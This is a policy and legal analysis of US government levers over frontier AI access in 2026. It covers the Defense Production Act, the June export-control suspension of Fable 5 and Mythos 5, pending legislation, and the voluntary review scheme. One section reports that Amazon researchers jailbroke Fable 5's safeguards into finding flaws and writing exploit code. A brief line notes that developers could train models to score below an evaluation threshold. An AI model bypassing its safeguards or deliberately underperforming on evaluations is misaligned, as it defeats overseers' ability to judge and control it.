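The April worry would probably have failed the first of these tests. No report mentions a rated order for Mythos, so officials had no evidence that one would not be enough, and the 70 newcomers would probably have needed only a few per cent of Anthropic's serving capacity. The equity rule is harder to apply because it depends on who counts as a supplier. If Commerce were allocating access to Mythos-class models, Anthropic would have borne the whole burden, as the only known supplier in April. If it were allocating AI computing in general, Google, Amazon and OpenAI would have had to share the burden.

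A set-aside might also have served the government worse than a rated order. In the earlier queueing example with ten machines, government requests would keep one machine busy and the 120 other organisations would keep 7.2 busy. Commerce could set aside two machines for the government and leave eight for everyone else, or a rated order could put the government first on all ten.

| Arrangement | Government's average wait (service times) | Everyone else's average wait (service times) |
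|---|---|---|
| One shared queue for ten machines | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rated order: government first on all ten | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Set-aside: two machines for government, eight for the rest | 0.33 | 0.88 |

With the set-aside, a government request must wait whenever the government's two reserved machines are busy, even if another machine is idle. A set-aside would still protect the government better during outages like Anthropic's in spring 2026, if the reserved machines run separately from the others.

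### Is running a model a "service"?

Congress also barred the president from using either power to control the general distribution of "any material in the civilian market" without making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot be met in any other way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Under Commerce's regulations, the president must personally approve these findings before the department makes such an allocation.

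This limit refers only to materials. In 1991 Congress added the word "services" to the allocation power but not to the limit. If running a model for customers is a service, officials could argue that they may ration it without making the two findings required for materials.

The case for calling computing capacity a service is strong because the customer sends a request and the provider does the work on machines the customer never touches. Rozenshtein also notes that the Act's definition of services includes developing a "critical technology item", though he raises this when discussing retraining a model. The counterargument is that the scarce resource is the chips, which are materials, and that an order rationing the use of a model also decides who benefits from the chips.

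A precedent from the pandemic supports caution. In March 2020 President Trump found that health and medical resources, including ventilators and protective equipment, met both conditions. He then let the health secretary control the civilian distribution of "such materials (including applicable services)". He made the findings before he claimed control over related services. But this was one executive order about medical supplies, and it doesn't bind a later president or a court.

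### Could officials use the Act to choose a company's customers?

A government lawyer would first point to the president's broad power to allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defence requires. Commerce can use a directive to prohibit a company from taking an action, so it might order Anthropic not to open accounts for 70 named organisations.

The regulations weigh against using allocation to keep a model from an organisation that officials think might leak it, because they treat allocation as a remedy for short supply. More machines would not resolve a concern about leaks. The closest lawful equivalent would be a temporary cap on the capacity available to new users, with Anthropic deciding which organisations shared it.

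Courts might be sceptical too. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that an agency has vast economic power. The Supreme Court recently relied on this doctrine to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. A judge would therefore have little precedent for either side.

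### The threat to Anthropic in February 2026

Two months before the dispute over Mythos, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act against Anthropic for a reason unrelated to computing power. The company's contract prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and warned that he would invoke the Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

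The government had applied the Act to AI before, but much more mildly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required AI companies to report on their training activities, safety test results and model weights. It relied on Title VII, which covers information gathering, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Republicans had criticised the reporting duties as overreach. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which would be a huge escalation, although Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

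Rozenshtein separates two demands the Pentagon might have made. One was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government would say this is an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic would say the restrictions are part of what it sells. Charlie Bullock, who has written about how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government.

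The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, which looks much more like an order for a new product. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a law that fills procedural gaps, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by compelling it to express values it rejects, but courts have not settled whether training a model is protected speech.

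If Hegseth had issued an order, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which can take only days. The threat could also work without an order, by persuading the company to give in. But it seemed inconsistent with Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, since the government would be forcing the company to supply something the government had called unsafe to rely on.

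### May a company refuse unusual work?

An order for standard access to Mythos would be hard to refuse, because Anthropic already sells it. An agency might want something else, such as a copy of the model on a classified network or a version without the company's monitoring. According to Baker, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and it did not.

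Commerce's regulations partly support Baker. A company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", and may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But both exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed" by Commerce, so the department can remove them in a particular case. The company would then have to argue that the Act itself does not authorize such an order, and the government would answer that the Act requires only that a company be "capable" of the work.

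The Transportation Department's parallel rules, also in the eCFR, are stricter on this point. A transport company may refuse only a service "not capable of being performed". If Commerce used that wording for AI, a developer that could do the work but chose not to could not refuse on that ground. The transport rules have another exception, for services that a company provides only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A similar rule for AI would protect a model that a developer keeps only for its own research, at least until the developer sells access.

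### An authority that keeps expiring

Title I expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap law extended it again, to 11 December. The president signed that law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Both powers are therefore in force in early December 2026 but are due to expire within days.

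Congress could plausibly give the Act another short extension by attaching it to a new stopgap law, as it did in September. On 5 December Representative Joe Courtney predicted a stopgap law lasting into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill before Congress that would renew the Act for five years, with changes.

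While the Defense Production Act is lapsed, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone concluded in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* (2025) that they could arguably still place new orders under rated contracts already awarded. An agency that wants a lasting claim on a model's capacity would therefore do well to sign a rated contract while the Act is in force and place orders under it as needed. The armed forces may have another option, because Commerce's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also implement priority powers under the Selective Service Act and related statutes.

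## Which laws let the US government cut off access to a model?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute required a developer to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary testing, disclaimed any licensing scheme. In August, five Democratic senators argued in a letter that the government's process for evaluating frontier models needs a basis in statute (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Officials who want to cut off access to a model therefore have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

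The Defense Production Act mostly governs which customers a supplier serves first, so it is a weak tool for cutting off anyone's access to a model. Export control law is a stronger tool. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. The president can then block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury uses this power to run sanctions. The Treasury's Russia sanctions cover some cloud services, so IEEPA can reach people who use American machines from abroad. But Congress has barred presidents from using it to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably count as such. Largely for this reason,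 Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rates IEEPA a weaker basis for cutting off a model than export control law. IEEPA would also be little use for keeping a model from an American bank or hospital, since there would usually be no foreign interest to block.

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president the more drastic power to close or take over any facility for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre answering requests over the internet is such a facility. However, Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph networks. Closing a data centre would also stop everything it runs, not just one model. No president has used the power against a computing service.

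### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

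The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States as well as customers abroad. Lutnick had not barred American citizens from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It might therefore be able to keep serving Americans if Commerce sent a similar letter again.

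After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5. Export law covers only foreign persons, but in practice the list determined which American organisations got Mythos 5 back.

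Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was unavailable from the evening of 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the model would return the next day (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), and Bove (2026) reported on 1 July that it had (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some sources say it returned on 18 June, but on that day four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick about its "continued unavailability" (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

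The withdrawal did not restore access to Mythos 5 for everyone who had used it. On 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government on their access.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

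David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that the bypass had broken the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said officials issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once the company had fixed the fault. He also claimed that the bypass provided the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

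Anthropic called the finding narrow. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It also warned that a recall over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry if officials applied the same standard to every company. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

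If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the same technique might still produce something worse than the harmless examples reported. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, had examined both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government published neither the Amazon report nor its own analysis, so the available evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the finding was.

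The administration has a better case on Anthropic's conduct, if Sacks is right that Amodei refused to act. Anthropic fixed the reported problem within about two weeks by training a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic did not mention a refusal in its statement of 12 June, and described the order as a misunderstanding. The four House members asked Lutnick whether officials had requested a voluntary fix before sending the letter, and how long they had given the company to respond.

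### The legal basis of the letter

The Commerce Department regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commodities, software and technology. The regulations govern exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

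Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get or use the item.

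BIS gives this kind of notice in an is-informed letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule, and BIS does not publish the letter. This is useful in an emergency, because a public proposal would give buyers time to stock up. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and sometimes turns the restriction into a public rule later.

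The June letter fits its legal basis poorly. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the danger that military-intelligence users could deploy the models. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives that fear some factual support because of the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. Lutnick did not explain why the requirement covered people with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian programmer working for an American company.

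The other difficulty is procedural. Section 4817 requires Commerce to consult other agencies and the public when it identifies an emerging technology. The House members asked whether Commerce had done so before treating Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as emerging technologies and, if not, what allowed it to skip that step.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* offers the best defence of the order's breadth. If officials believe that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, it is cautious to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. A worldwide order also closes a loophole, since a Chinese or Russian service could otherwise work through an account in a friendly country. This reasoning supports a short suspension of Fable 5, which anyone could buy. It applies less well to Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already vetted its users and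 the Amazon report concerned Fable's safeguards.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that is-informed letters were familiar but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Commerce could have used a more predictable method. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models with certain measurable capabilities in a holding category on its public control list, so that every developer would know the threshold.

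### Weights, outputs and remote use

Commerce's power to require a licence also depends on whether it is controlling the model's weights, the model's answers, or the use of a model that stays on its developer's machines.

| What Commerce might control | Whom the control would affect | Why it might be an export | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreigners who receive or work with the file | The file is itself the technology | Customers never receive it |
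| Outputs | Foreign users who receive dangerous answers | An answer may contain information needed to build a controlled item | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |
| Remote use | Every foreign user | Enough answers could help a rival copy the model | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |

Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a "deemed export". For example, if an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco is an Indian citizen on a work visa, showing them controlled technology may legally count as exporting it to India. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

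Rozenshtein considers model weights the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. But a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, not its ordinary customers. It could also make foreign talent harder to recruit and keep some of the people best able to repair a model's safeguards from working on it.

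A model's answer can be technology in the legal sense, which covers information necessary for developing, producing or using certain items. An answer explaining how to build an intrusion tool that the regulations cover might therefore need a licence. The user receives the answer, so there would be no dispute about whether it had been released. But such a control would apply only to dangerous answers, and Lutnick named the models themselves. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep dangerous answers from them. That would depend on how serious the bypass was, which is disputed.

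Remote use is the hardest to treat as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software through the cloud is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in late June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because the person has not yet learned anything from it. A Fable 5 customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

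Commerce could reply that AI models differ from ordinary software because a rival can copy some of their abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to the rule for object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The possibility of laborious copying has therefore not been enough in the past to make sharing object code a deemed export. The comparison is weaker for a model like Mythos, which can be dangerous in a spy's hands even if the spy never copies it.

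Advisory opinions do not bind a court, and BIS can change its position. But when an agency takes one position for over a decade and then reverses it in a letter to one company, it gives people reason to suspect that it is stretching its powers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives has voted to give BIS the power that Commerce appeared to assume in June. It passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access. Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines this as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item, if Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

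The Act's sponsors were concerned that Chinese companies could rent time in other countries on the advanced chips that American law restricted them from buying. But the definition is broad enough to cover a model too. One co-sponsor told the House that the Act would apply to people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but its text refers to any foreign person, without listing countries. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about any regulations it planned under the Act, but would not need Congress's approval.

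The bill's supporters said it was needed because existing law did not cover remote use, which undercuts the June letter. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items." If he is right, Lutnick could not treat a customer's use of Fable 5 as an export.

Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) more cautiously describes the 2018 Act as not explicitly addressing remote access. That wording leaves Commerce room to argue that the bill only clarifies a power Commerce already has. Courts also give limited weight to what a later Congress thinks an earlier law means. The BIS opinions are better evidence because they record how the responsible agency read the rules.

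The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. The Senate version may be narrower. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports the legislation, criticises the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure services as too limited. If the final law covered only renting machines, it might not apply to a developer that runs its own model and sells its answers.

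Even the House version would not let officials control American users' access. Commerce could use it to keep a model from a bank in Tokyo, but not from a bank in Ohio with an all-American staff. A developer that could not tell foreign users from American ones might still cut off both, as Anthropic did in June.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued over the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had built its product with Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It called the harm from losing the model "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard, and asked the court to strike down the order and stop the government from enforcing it. Anthropic did not join the case.

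Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also invoked IEEPA's protection for informational materials. Arguments about the limits of government power matter more than usual here, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary law that lets people challenge agencies for acting arbitrarily. A challenger is therefore unlikely to win just by arguing that the government misjudged the bypass, and has to show that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

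Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims a few days after the government withdrew the order. No judge decided whether using a model remotely is an export, or whether Commerce may impose a worldwide licence requirement to keep a model from a few countries' intelligence services. The government could therefore try the same legal theory again.

Such orders are hard to test in court when the government withdraws them quickly. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill has reason to negotiate rather than sue, and HSF Kramer advises other companies that cooperation may work better than litigation. Customers have less to lose by suing, but their cases can become moot as soon as the developer reaches a deal.

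### Could a shortage of compute justify an export control?

The 2018 Act gives no clear basis for restricting a model because its developer is short of computing power. The Act's two main purposes for controls are to keep items from adding to other countries' military strength in ways that harm American security and to further foreign policy. The main law before it, the Export Administration Act of 1979, also allowed controls to prevent an excessive drain of scarce materials abroad, but Congress did not include scarcity among the purposes of the 2018 Act.

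Neither section 744.22 nor section 4817 depends on whether computing power is scarce, though officials might argue that a shortage is a security matter when foreign customers are using machines that the NSA needs. Section 744.22 is about who will use an item and for what, so a French hospital scanning its own code does not become a military-intelligence user when Anthropic is short of capacity. Section 4817 concerns technologies that are essential to national security, and a model's importance to security does not depend on how many customers are waiting to use it.

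An export control would also be a bad remedy for a slowdown, because an American company's scan can take up as much capacity as a foreign company's, and Commerce could not use the law to limit the American company. The Defense Production Act is much better suited to the April worry about the 70 organisations.

Limited computing power could still influence an export decision that officials justify on other grounds. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the power to change the list of approved organisations but gave no criteria for changing it. An official who feared that new users would slow the government's service could leave some off the list, and outsiders could not tell that this was the reason. No report suggests that this happened in June. Published criteria would make such exclusions harder.

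The commitments Anthropic announced on 30 June, as the dispute ended, included "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". Anthropic did not say how large the allocation would be. It was for testing AI models, so it would not necessarily speed up an agency's search for flaws in its own networks.

### The free-speech objection

Stopping the release of a model may also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that software carries ideas and technical knowledge and that people need good software tools to express themselves. It bases this argument on its fight against export controls on encryption software in the 1990s.

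Court rulings that treat code as speech give developers only limited protection. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does even when the code is also speech.

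A developer who wants to publish weights can argue that a licence requirement is a ban on publishing. The government would answer that nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights for their ideas, and that it is concerned with what the weights enable a computer to do. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software that its maker has widely disseminated. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes this exemption as a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence seems stronger for companies that publish open-weight models, since Anthropic sold the use of Fable 5 and gave nobody a copy.

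When a model stays on its developer's machines, its users also have a speech claim, because they ask questions and receive text, and courts have long held that people have a right to receive information. A ban on all foreign use blocks legal research and translation along with attacks, so the government would have to explain why a narrower control on hacking requests would not work. Its best answer in June was that Amazon had just got past the narrower control, but that answer weakened once Anthropic improved the safeguards.

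The order's lack of standards may be its greatest constitutional weakness. Courts distrust licensing schemes that let officials decide without fixed criteria who may speak, because officials can use them to punish people they dislike. Lutnick had set no test that Anthropic's models failed, and the government did not restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. A federal judge has since ruled that the Pentagon's measures against the company were unlawful retaliation for its speech. That ruling did not cover the Commerce Department, so a challenger would still need evidence that Lutnick meant to punish Anthropic and was not simply reacting to the Amazon report.

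A national security emergency could still justify a temporary order, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on such questions. A lawsuit of this kind must also challenge an official act, such as Lutnick's letter, and the April objection did not provide one.

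## Are the government's voluntary arrangements voluntary in practice?

In 2026, the US government influenced access to AI models mostly through requests. Officials call the resulting arrangements voluntary, and legally they are. But the officials who made these requests had powers they had recently used against one of the companies, and developers had reason to think that refusing would hurt them more than agreeing.

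### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June after weeks of argument among his advisers. They had considered requiring government approval of new AI systems, and an earlier draft gave officials 90 days to review a model, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May because he disliked parts of the order and feared it would hold America back in its competition with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly objected to him in person. The version Trump signed made participation voluntary and cut the review to 30 days at most.

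Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the scheme:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking.
2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and count as covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others.
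3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press summaries often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, its partners could have it by 31 March. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have exclusive access, so officials could then ask for a longer delay to public release without exceeding the 30 days. The order also has no test for who qualifies as a trusted partner and no procedure for settling disagreements over the list.

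Section 3(c) only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Section 5(a) preserves every power that Congress has given to an agency. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those powers to require an export licence for two of Anthropic's models. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. A developer whose model officials kept for 45 days, or a bank that they left off a partner list, would need another law to sue under.

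### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was the first company to hold back a launch at the government's request after the order, before officials had finished designing the scheme. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model the day before with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model's abilities were similar to Mythos's.

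On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that OpenAI chose the partners and told officials afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Altman had told his staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is the better evidence because Altman was describing the process to colleagues, while the public statement had to be acceptable to the officials whose cooperation OpenAI needed.

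OpenAI would not have restricted access on its own initiative. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI had concluded that its most powerful version, Sol, did not reach the highest risk level for hacking under its own safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI objected that a process like this keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default. It agreed because it thought cooperating was the best way to get a wider release within weeks.

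Specialists at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that a green light had been given, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided the timing and scope of releases. But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from government leaders.

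The White House official was right that the law did not require OpenAI to get permission. In practice, though, the company asked for the government's agreement, waited for it, and launched two days after getting it.

Altman's account supports the view that the process was cooperative. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a collaborative exchange with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He approved of government testing as long as the process was understandable, fair and quick, and expected the next review to go more smoothly. He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

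### The framework that officials did not publish

The order gave officials 60 days to turn the scheme into a working framework. On 4 August they reviewed a version with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people Axios interviewed after the meetings.

Those people said that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and that officials had not defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order was more precise, because the NSA's director was to apply a measured threshold. A developer can ask whether its model is covered but cannot determine this itself, and a smaller company that missed the meeting would have little idea what to ask.

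Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, log who used them and limit employees' access during the 30-day review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that the developer's own staff could not freely use the model while the government had it. If so, the review would hurt developers much more than a delayed release alone, because AI companies use their newest models in their own research. The reported wording could also refer to government employees.

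The framework excludes open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them after release, so developers seem able to avoid the review by publishing their weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that many of the best open models are Chinese, and a former Biden adviser thought the exemption could help their makers. But some American companies that publish weights were not pleased to be exempt, and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

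Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that lobbies for federal AI rules, sent Trump a coalition letter urging him to release the framework. In August, senators had asked which agencies would decide whether a model was a security risk, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*). They warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards foreign ones.

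A columnist in Semafor's *View* defended some of the secrecy, arguing that the framework gives the government a head start in learning what new models can do. It does not certify that they are safe, on the columnist's account, because nobody yet knows how to do that. The columnist added that the government could use what it learns for both attack and defence, and would want to keep it private anyway. This is a good reason to classify the benchmark, since attackers could learn from a published test which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But it does not justify withholding the length of the review, the offices involved or the qualifications of a trusted partner.

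### Who chooses the trusted partners?

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-found flaws. Days later CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. The story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people for that claim. It cites one anonymous person for the statement that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access, and one person for the prediction that programmes like Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that any engagement with its experts is voluntary.

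The official documents do not support the claim about Gold Eagle. In the order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, check flaws and organise repairs. A different section covers the choice of partners. The White House (2026) described the same repair work when it announced the programme, and did not mention partner lists. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* nevertheless reported CNBC's single-source claim as fact.

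The broader claim that officials help decide who gets access has much better support. It matches the order's clause on choosing partners together, Altman's memo about GPT-5.6, and Lutnick's list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 in late June. CNBC's source may have described the government's role correctly but named the wrong programme for it.

By September, companies badly wanted to become trusted partners and did not know how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Being on the list lets a company scan its systems with a new model before attackers or competitors have it. In the June order, Trump had told agencies to make covered frontier models easier to get, where appropriate, for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Organisations of that size are unlikely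 to have Washington lobbyists who can find out about an unpublished process.

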